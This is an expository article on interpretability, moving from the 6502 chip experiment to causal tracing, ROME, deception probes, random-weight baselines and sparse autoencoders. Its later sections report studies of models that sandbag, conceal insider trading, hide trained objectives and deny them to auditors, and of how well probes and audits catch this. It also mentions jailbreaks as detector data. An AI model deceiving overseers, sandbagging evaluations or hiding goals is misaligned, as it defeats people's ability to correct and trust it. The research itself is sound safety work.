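| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the chip's 3,510 transistors.)

No part of the chip is specific to any game, though a neuroscientist might have concluded that the 186 transistors in the second row were specialised, some for *Donkey Kong* and others for *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. The games differ only in their instructions, and the transistors carry out small general jobs, such as one step in an addition. If disabling a transistor stops only *Donkey Kong*, it is probably because the other two games can draw their first frame without that job.

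The label therefore depends on which games the researchers happened to test. Suppose that 30% of all games need a particular operation to start. The chance that exactly one game in a set of three needs it is:

$$3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^2 \approx 0.44$$

In a set of 20 games, the chance is:

$$20 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^{19} \approx 0.007$$

A transistor involved in that operation would often look specific to one game in the smaller test, but almost never in the larger one. Calling the 1,565 transistors in the first row unnecessary would be just as wrong, because the test ended at the first frame and could not detect a transistor that a game needs only later.

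The experiment did establish causal facts, since disabling those transistors stops those games. But it would be a mistake to describe a part's function by naming the behaviour that fails without it.

### Recording the activity

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate changes with a property of the outside world. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's rate with the brightness of the pixel the console had just displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. In a brain, they might have been mistaken for brightness detectors, but none of the five examples in the paper is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because the chip's activity and the picture on the screen both change from one stage of the game to the next.

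The team then looked at correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a model that assumed independence was badly wrong about how often many transistors switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in groups of neurons and hoped that it would reveal how neurons interact. The chip's transistors interact in a very simple way and produce very similar statistics, so the pattern is weak evidence about the kind of interaction that produced it.

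Averaging the activity of neighbouring transistors, much as brain scans average over many neurons, also produced brain-like signals. Different regions had their own rhythms. The mix of slow and fast fluctuations resembled one that some neuroscientists take as a sign that a brain is poised between order and disorder. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation.

Jonas and Kording also used these averages to test for **Granger causality**. Region A "Granger-causes" region B if A's past activity, combined with B's, predicts B's future activity better than B's past activity alone. Some of the results were right, such as the influence of the registers on the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.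 Nobody could have told which links were real without already knowing how the chip works.

The last analysis used all the transistors at once. The team looked for a few underlying patterns that could account for most of the activity, a technique called dimension reduction. Their version approximates the recorded activity $X$ as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

$$X \approx WH$$

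Here $H$ contains six patterns of activity over time, and $W$ records how strongly each transistor contributes to each pattern. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method represents activity as a sum of learned, unlabeled components.

To name the six patterns, the team compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the clock, which keeps the parts of the chip in step. Another followed the signal that marks whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. A neuroscientist who found such matches in a brain would usually conclude that the brain "cares about" those variables. The chip does depend on both signals, but knowing this does not explain how it processes information. The matches were also easier to find than they would be in a brain, where nobody has a list of the right signals. And the team had looked for six patterns because that number gave the most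 interpretable results.

### Was it a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists said they had thought of the same experiment years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the chip, whereas evolution shaped the brain over millions of years. Brains also have backup circuits, behave less predictably than chips, and rewire themselves as they learn. In the brain, Sejnowski said, "the software is the hardware", whereas a chip can run any program without changing its wiring.

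Many of these differences should have made the chip easier to study. It has one kind of part and no randomness, and it cannot reorganise itself to compensate for damage. But Sejnowski's point about software limits what the removal experiment can show. No transistor could have been specific to *Donkey Kong*, because the game exists only in memory. Evolution and learning change the brain's wiring, and training sets the wiring of an artificial network, so some parts of either may really be specialised. The experiment shows that a part can look specialised when it is not, which is a reason to check claims of specialisation in brains but not to reject them.

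Another objection is that the behaviours were badly chosen. Starting a video game uses many of the chip's abilities at once, so a failure could have many causes. Jonas and Kording agreed, writing that removing transistors could have given more meaningful results if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation. They could have written such a program, but they kept to the games because neuroscientists cannot make an animal use just one kind of computation. Their data were therefore complete about the inside of the chip but covered a very narrow range of what it can do. They needed different experiments and a better idea of what to look for, rather than more recordings of the same behaviours.

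With a good theory, the same kind of data can be very informative. Jonas and Kording note that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contains them. Engineers do roughly this. Zhou and colleagues describe older methods that recover larger modules from a bare list of gates and connections. In one of their case studies, an AI agent started from the physical layout of a modern chip component and produced an exact working model in a standard design language in under ten minutes. Such software and agents can draw on decades of knowledge about how people design digital circuits.

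Even so, success at such a task can be hard to interpret. In another of their experiments, an agent was given a circuit's specification and a copy of the circuit with eight planted faults, and had to write tests that exposed each fault. With one set of instructions, it spent 33% of its actions analysing the circuit's structure and succeeded in 6 of 9 valid runs. With shorter instructions that described the circuit as a black box, it spent 2% of its actions on that analysis and succeeded in 3 of 5. The samples are small, but the agent could evidently succeed without analysing the structure much.

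Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests describing the chip one module at a time and then using the wiring diagram to combine the descriptions. That might satisfy an electrical engineer, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy like those engineers build. Jonas told Science News that neuroscientists should be wary of collecting large datasets without theories that the data could confirm or refute. Such theories are harder to get for the brain than for the chip, because the theory of adders came from the people who invented them.

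### Later attempts

Kording returned to the chip with the narrower goal of finding out, from recordings alone, which transistors influence which others. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) first determined the true influences by altering each transistor and noting which others changed within half a tick of the chip's clock. In one stretch of *Donkey Kong*, real influences were rare, with about 300 among 36,000 pairs.

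With so few real links, even a method that wrongly flagged only 5% of the other pairs would report mostly false links, as in the candidate-gene studies. Wang and Kording therefore used a score, with a maximum of 1, that is high only if most of a method's top-ranked pairs are real links. On *Donkey Kong*, correlation, Granger causality and two other standard methods scored 0.13 or less on average.

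The team then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on recordings of pairs from one half of the chip's transistors, labelled with the right answers. It scored 0.48 on pairs from the other half, using recordings from times not included in training. It scored about as well on *Pitfall* (0.44) and *Space Invaders* (0.49) without further training, so it had learned something about the chip, not just one game.

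This was a large improvement, but the method needs many known answers from the same kind of system. A neuroscientist could perhaps get them by stimulating some neurons, then predict the links among the rest. The influences also changed over time. Altering transistor 452 affected many others at one moment and barely any at another, and altering transistor 134 had no effect on the transistors wired to it at the moment tested. Even a perfect list of influences would therefore have to include when each applied, and still would not explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

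Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, followed up the removal experiment with a system that nobody had designed by hand. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network of 19 artificial neurons that played *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people.

Removing neuron 0 alone made little difference, but cutting just its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Neuron 0 stands for "do nothing". One input excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that connection, neuron 0 became overactive and the player froze. Cutting the exciting input as well restored the network's performance.

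To detect such effects, the team removed many combinations of parts and calculated each part's **Shapley value**, its average contribution to the score:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orderings}} \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The Shapley value of part $i$ is the average change in score when it is added to the network, taken over every order in which the $N$ parts can be added one by one. $S$ is the set of parts already present when part $i$ is added, and $v$ is the score that a set achieves. In an invented example, the network scores 50 with the exciting input but without the self-connection, and 300 in every other case. The self-connection adds 250 points if the input is already there and nothing if it is not, so its Shapley value is 125. The input subtracts 250 points if the self-connection is missing and nothing otherwise, so its value is −125. Removing only the input from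 the full network would not change the score, so a researcher who removed one part at a time would miss its role.

In the real network, this method ranked neuron 0 as the most important. But the number of combinations grows so fast that the team had to sample 1,000 orderings even for this tiny network. Testing just the pairs of transistors on the 6502 would take about 6.2 million runs per game. Fakhar and Hilgetag also note that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. To find the mechanism, they used the ranking to choose a few connections and examined those in detail, so the open-ended search again supplied candidates for a targeted one.

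Interpretability researchers have also built test systems with known answers. *InterpBench* (2024) provides small language-model-style networks trained to carry out a specified algorithm through a known circuit, while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary trained networks. Researchers can use them to check whether a method finds the right circuit. A method that passes may still miss kinds of circuit in a language model that nobody has thought to include in a test.

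## Testing language models for expected concepts

Nobody designed the circuits inside a large language model, so researchers have no blueprint to check their results against. Many start with something they expect the model to contain, such as a fact or a sign of lying, and look for it in the activations. They usually find something, but have had a harder time showing that it is what they were looking for.

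### Where a model keeps a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a language model stores facts, such as the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They chose the facts in advance and used a method called causal tracing to test every layer for each one.

The method runs the model three times on a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its activations. In the second they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually makes the model get the answer wrong. In the third they add the same noise but restore one saved activation, at one word and one layer, and let the model finish. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information the model needed:

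$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last word of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes each word separately. At the last word of the name, restoring the MLP's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's recovered 1.6. The team proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the subject's name.

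To test this, they changed the weights of one of these MLPs. Their editing method, ROME, treats part of the MLP as a lookup table with weights $W$. A list of numbers $k$ that represents the subject goes in, and a list $v$ that represents what the model knows about it comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME looks for new weights $\hat{W}$:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

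Here $K$ and $V$ hold the entries already in the table, $k_*$ represents the Space Needle, and $v_*$ is a value that makes the model answer "Paris". The condition inserts the new fact, and the minimisation changes the other entries as little as possible. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the inserted answer 99.8% of the time. The edits also held for other wordings and left most unrelated facts unchanged. This looked like good evidence that the team had found where the model stored its facts.

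Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work best. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, reproduced correctly, then tried to overwrite each one at nine layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. Yet edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other layer they tried, except the last, achieved more than 96%.

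Edits at layer 6 worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Nearly all the edits succeeded, so tracing had little variation in success to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success and other models. Tracing did help to predict success in a task designed to resemble tracing, though the choice of layer mattered far more. In that task, an edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name.

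Tracing may still be right about how information moves through the model. Restoring an activation shows that information about the answer passes through that point, while editing shows where new weights can override the old answer, and these can be different places. However, the result undermines the use of a successful edit to confirm where a fact is stored. If an edit at layer 6 works whether or not the fact is there, its success is almost no evidence of the fact's location.

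Later results suggest that tracing is more stable for averages than for single facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced only one fact, the location of the Eiffel Tower, but three different wordings gave results as far apart as layers 16, 12 and 20. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) averaged over many facts and found the same two important sites in all four models tested, one at the end of the subject's name and one at the position of the answer. Two other methods, including disabling MLPs, supported the earlier site. Researchers still use tracing to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026) describes an editing method that picks the seven neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. This choice may work well, but given the result from Hase and colleagues, tracing alone doesn't justify it.

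### Probes for deception

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect when a language model is being deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. In both cases they feed it the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as if the model had written it. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. It isn't given the activations for the end of the statement, so it can't just learn whether the statement is true.

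The team tested the probes in more realistic settings, in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Researchers often score such tests by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999, which is impressive for probes trained on simple facts. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still cautioned that current probes were not yet robust.

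A probe for deception needs a threshold above which a response counts as deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose one meant to flag 1% of ordinary, harmless responses, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual words pooled across all responses, although the probe judges a response by the average score of its words. Correcting the threshold reduced detection in role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

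A false-alarm rate of 1% would also make most alarms wrong if deception were rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 responses are deceptive. At the corrected rate, the probe would catch 73 of them and flag 999 honest responses, so only about 7% of its alarms would be right. Stricter thresholds can make a probe miss many more cases. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsified claims by AI agents. It caught 56.8% of cases when false alarms were limited to 2%, but only 18.9% when they were limited to 1%.

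Some of the false alarms suggest what else the probes respond to. Natarajan and colleagues found that the original recipe flagged a lot of harmless fiction. In one test, they told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained several models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Probe scores were clearly higher for one of the sandbagging models. But the probes also gave false alarms for models with harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, and the second team remained unsure whether the probes were measuring deception.

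Several studies from 2026 tested whether such probes work in new settings. Natarajan and colleagues applied the original method to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play and tested it on insider trading and sandbagging. Cooney and colleagues went beyond models told to lie by training 13 models to have a hidden habit, such as inventing academic citations, and to deny it when asked.

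In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used much more varied training data, with 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Half of the transcripts contained a falsehood that the model should have recognised. Their probes also used more of the activations, including several layers at once. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues.

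| Study | Training data | New setting | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | honest and deceptive instructions | ten sets of responses | 0.374 to 0.984, average 0.689 |
| Yoo and Skapars | role-play | insider trading (two versions) | 0.874 and 0.706 |
| Yoo and Skapars | role-play | sandbagging | 0.606 |
| Cooney and colleagues | honest and deceptive instructions | models trained to lie | 0.75 |
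| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 163,016 varied transcripts | models trained to hide a goal | 0.63 to 0.997, median 0.91 |

The original probes had learned a distinction that held in their training data but not elsewhere. Their poor results do not mean that the models' activations lacked the necessary information. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on examples from each of their ten sets, and nine of the ten probes scored at least 0.993. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on the new settings and got scores of 0.869 to 0.950.

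Yoo and Skapars partly corrected this without using examples from the new settings. They found the 100 main directions along which the activations varied in the role-play data, then had a language model describe each one and judge how well it would carry over. Restricting the probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder version of insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

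In Cooney and colleagues' study, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 on models told to lie to 0.75 on models trained to lie. At its fixed threshold, the probe did barely better than guessing. The best detector was a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning, but the team had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage.

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that deception probes can generalize. Their probes also worked on Chinese models that make false statements about politically sensitive topics, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But a much simpler method did about as well on the hidden goals. The team asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared its probabilities of answering yes and no, which gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. They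 also warned that false alarms could still be a problem in real use.

### Networks with random weights

A dead salmon in a brain scanner seemed to respond to pictures of people because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested in its brain. Neuroscientists could fix that by adding the correction, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability researchers have a deeper problem, because their data often fit several explanations equally well.

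A network with random weights is the equivalent of a dead fish. In one demonstration, the team replaced the weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive. This is possible because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. A sentence containing "dreadful" still produces different activations from one containing "delightful", and a probe can learn the difference.

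Other methods have similar problems. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders often get similar scores on trained and random models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Researchers have also proved that some methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can find a match in a random network.

The basic remedy is to apply the same method to many random versions of the network and see how often they do as well as the trained one. If $T$ is the score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and $B$ is the number of random networks, the p-value is:

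$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least } T}{B + 1}$$

The team tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 random networks for each. For the film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For this task's random networks, the team kept the trained numbers that represent each word and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the final layers of the trained BERT did significantly better than probes on these networks.

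The test can therefore reject some findings and keep others. But with 20 random networks the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a finding passes the usual 5% threshold only if the trained network beats all 20. A researcher who tests a dozen layers and corrects for multiple comparisons would need several hundred random networks. If a finding fails the test, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that BERT has learned anything about sentiment, though BERT may have.

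The team calls this a very low bar. A probe could easily beat a random network and still measure the wrong thing, since a trained model really does represent whether it is writing fiction. They therefore propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate that has to compete with others. Researchers would first specify which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest average error:

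$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(q(C),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $C$ is the network and the inputs of interest, and $q$ is a question such as "What will the output be if we remove this part?" $q(C)$ is the true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference between them.

Suppose a model can produce an answer by either of two routes, A and B. If researchers test only whether each route is enough by itself, "the model uses A" and "the model uses B" fit the results equally well. Removing A helps distinguish these explanations from a third, that the model can use either route, because the model still produces the answer. If several explanations still have the same error after all the tests, researchers should report that uncertainty.

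This also clarifies what causal tracing can establish. Researchers can measure the effect of restoring an activation, but the claim that the activation marks where a mechanism operates is an interpretation, and several mechanisms could produce the same effect. The wider proposal is still a sketch. The team tested only the comparison with random networks, and only on small models.

### Weak effects or ambiguous tests?

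The candidate-gene studies of depression failed largely because the real effects were tiny and the samples small. Most of the failures described here had a different cause. ROME's edits worked almost every time, and the deception probes separated honest from deceptive responses very well in some settings, but researchers would have expected the same results under a rival hypothesis. For example, a deception probe trained on models pretending to be deceptive could have learned to detect pretending, and the false alarms on fiction fit that explanation.

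*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how such an ambiguity can mislead. A model receives a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to the rival every time, then trained probes to read the true number from its activations. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the number was still readable from the activations, although the first result alone could easily suggest that the model had learned to hide it.

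With an ally, the true number and the number the model should report are always the same, so the first probe could have learned either. With a rival they are always opposite, which means that the two possible scores for the same probe add up to one:

$$\text{AUROC for the required answer} = 1 - \text{AUROC for the truth}$$

The first probe therefore detected the required answer almost perfectly, at 0.994. More conversations with allies could not have shown which of the two it had learned. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have just read a copy of the number from the prompt. So the experiment shows that the information was still there, but not that the model used it.

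Sample size matters to some extent. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes kept improving as training transcripts increased from about 3,000 to 153,000, even though the mixture of 28 kinds of transcript stayed the same. But in Natarajan and colleagues' study, the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Choosing examples on which the rival hypotheses disagree seems to help more than collecting more examples of the same kind.

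Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though only one of them was lying. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, so it was not relying on the wording. But it might have been detecting that one model had been trained on the topic, rather than that the model was lying.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained another model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free users, which is some evidence that training on the topic is not enough to trigger it. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. If they are right, an auditor who questions a model in the wrong setting could get a reassuring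 result even from a probe that works correctly.

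## Cataloguing features with sparse autoencoders

An auditor who uses a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers hoped to list a model's features first and then search the list for anything important. Between 2023 and 2024, the longest lists grew from a few thousand features to tens of millions. Researchers have since compared the method with simpler ones and often found it worse, and by late 2026 some were arguing for a return to studying individual neurons.

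### From thousands of features to millions

A neuron in an artificial network computes a single number from its inputs, and researchers first tried to understand networks one neuron at a time. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One in a small language model was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation was **superposition**, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a direction across many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

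In 2023 a team at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts in a one-layer language model. They decomposed the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person rated neurons and features without knowing which were which, and gave the features much higher scores. The team also had a language model write a short description of each feature and neuron, then measured how well a model could predict its activity from the description alone. The predictions were more accurate for features than for neurons.

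Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active, leaving about 12 million. The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team amplified it far beyond its normal range, the model generated statements that it was the bridge. Striking examples can make a catalogue look better than it is. As a commenter on *i am the golden gate bridge* pointed out, the team also put 1,000 randomly selected features from each dictionary online, so readers could judge the typical ones.

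Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but the team found features in it for only about 60% of them. Concepts that were rare in the text were more likely to be missing, much as a GWAS tends to miss rare variants.

### Detecting harmful requests

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers cannot check a dictionary against one. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead tested whether dictionaries were useful. They tried to detect prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful.

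The team collected harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They also made some alarming requests harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. A further 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used two jailbreaks and two ways of making requests harmless that were absent from the training data. A detector that had learned only superficial patterns should do badly on these.

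All the detectors used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. An ordinary probe uses all the activations $x$, while a sparse probe uses only a small set $S$ of dictionary entries:

$$s_{\text{ordinary}} = w \cdot x, \qquad s_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i \in S} v_i\, f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of entry $i$, and $w$ and $v_i$ are weights learned from the examples. The team expected the sparse probe to work better on new prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful entries has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns.

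The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A sparse probe with one entry could not fit the training data. With about 20 entries, it fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the new ones. The team suspected that the dictionary lacked features specific to conversations, so they trained it further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

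Part of the reason is that a dictionary rebuilds the activations imperfectly. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the ordinary probe's score splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot \varepsilon$$

An ordinary probe trained on $\hat{x}$ alone did significantly worse on the new prompts, so some of the useful information was in the error. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild activations across all kinds of text. If harmful intent accounted for 0.1% of the variation in activations, a dictionary could lose it completely and explain only 0.1 percentage points less of the variation.

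Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the ordinary probe may be combining many related ones. The result therefore does not show that the dictionary missed a concept the model has. Either way, the ordinary probe is better for detecting harmful requests.

The dictionary did help the team find and remove accidental differences between the two training datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Removing them may have helped the ordinary probe, which could otherwise have learned to detect the brackets. But the team thought they could probably have found the problem without a dictionary.

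This result came from one task on one model, and Smith and colleagues wrote that it would not have changed their plans by itself. But several other groups had reported similarly disappointing results, and the DeepMind team made research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They kept the method as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour. Others have continued to develop it, including members of Anthropic's fellows programme, who described a new version in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

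### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues think the disappointing studies used sparse autoencoders for the wrong task. They believe the method suits unknown concepts better than known ones, and they support this view by sorting earlier studies into those two groups.

The negative studies all began with a known concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) set 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet sounds happy. Probes on dictionary entries were no better than probes on the original activations, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on a smaller model and found four simpler methods that detected the concepts better, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. They also tried to make a model talk about each concept, and both written instructions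 and further training worked better than amplifying a dictionary entry.

In the studies with positive results, researchers used sparse autoencoders to find concepts. Movva and colleagues looked for properties of news headlines that predict how many readers engage with them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe those features. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or counting phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

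Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a closely related method to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and interventions on the features supported this. In another example, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a feature for a sum of roughly 40 and 50 with one for a last digit of 5, and few researchers would have thought to train a probe for either feature.

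Peng and colleagues offer a good reason for the pattern. An entry that is active for only some of the relevant text makes a bad detector, but it can still give researchers a hypothesis to test in other ways. A GWAS hit is useful in a similar way before anyone has identified the causal gene.

The evidence fits the distinction less neatly than their sorting suggests. Looking for unexpected flaws in a dataset is a discovery task, but Kantamneni and colleagues matched sparse autoencoders at it with simple methods. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the same project, says that promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the team had found a strong alternative. Smith and colleagues also mention a few successes with known concepts, such as recognising regular expressions, the search patterns programmers use.

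The positive studies also provide different amounts of evidence. Movva and colleagues compared their method with alternatives, so their study supports the claim that dictionaries are good at discovery. The work on rhyming shows that the method can produce a surprising, testable explanation, but not that another method would have missed it. The known-or-unknown distinction is a reasonable guide to where dictionaries are worth trying, as long as researchers still compare them with something simpler.

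### Finding a hidden objective

Measuring how well a method discovers unknown things is hard because nobody knows what it missed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking other people to find it.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One flaw was a tendency to prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Further training taught the model to exploit some of the flaws and not to reveal this. The model then also exploited flaws that the documents described but that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models rather than a few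 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three identified the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not find it.

This shows that auditors can sometimes discover an objective they were not told to look for. It is weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders, because the successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, and they could find important clues by reading training documents that described the flaws. Four teams is also a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

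The objective may also have been unusually easy to recognise. The model had been trained on many documents that described the flaws explicitly, so it probably had clear features for them. An objective that emerged by accident during training might not correspond to a concept that anyone has written about.

### Why there is no single catalogue

A geneticist who repeats a GWAS in new people tests the same variants, because the variants exist whether or not anyone studies them. The entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, by contrast, come from training the autoencoder, which is separate from training the model, and a different training process can produce different entries.

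In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on the same part of Meta's Llama 3 8B model, using the same text. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values for training. Two dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features. Dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty were more consistent across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest entries and set the rest to zero.

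An overlap of 30% could mean that each dictionary captures part of a longer list. Suppose the model has $N$ features and each training run finds $n$ of them at random. The expected share of one dictionary that also appears in another is $n/N$, so:

$$N = \frac{n}{\text{share in common}} = \frac{131{,}000}{0.3} \approx 437{,}000$$

If this were right, researchers could complete the list by combining enough dictionaries. But the overlap could also be low because the activations have no natural list of parts, and each run divides them in a different but equally good way. The combined list would then grow without ever becoming complete.

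Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A larger dictionary gives a finer description, but no size is obviously right.

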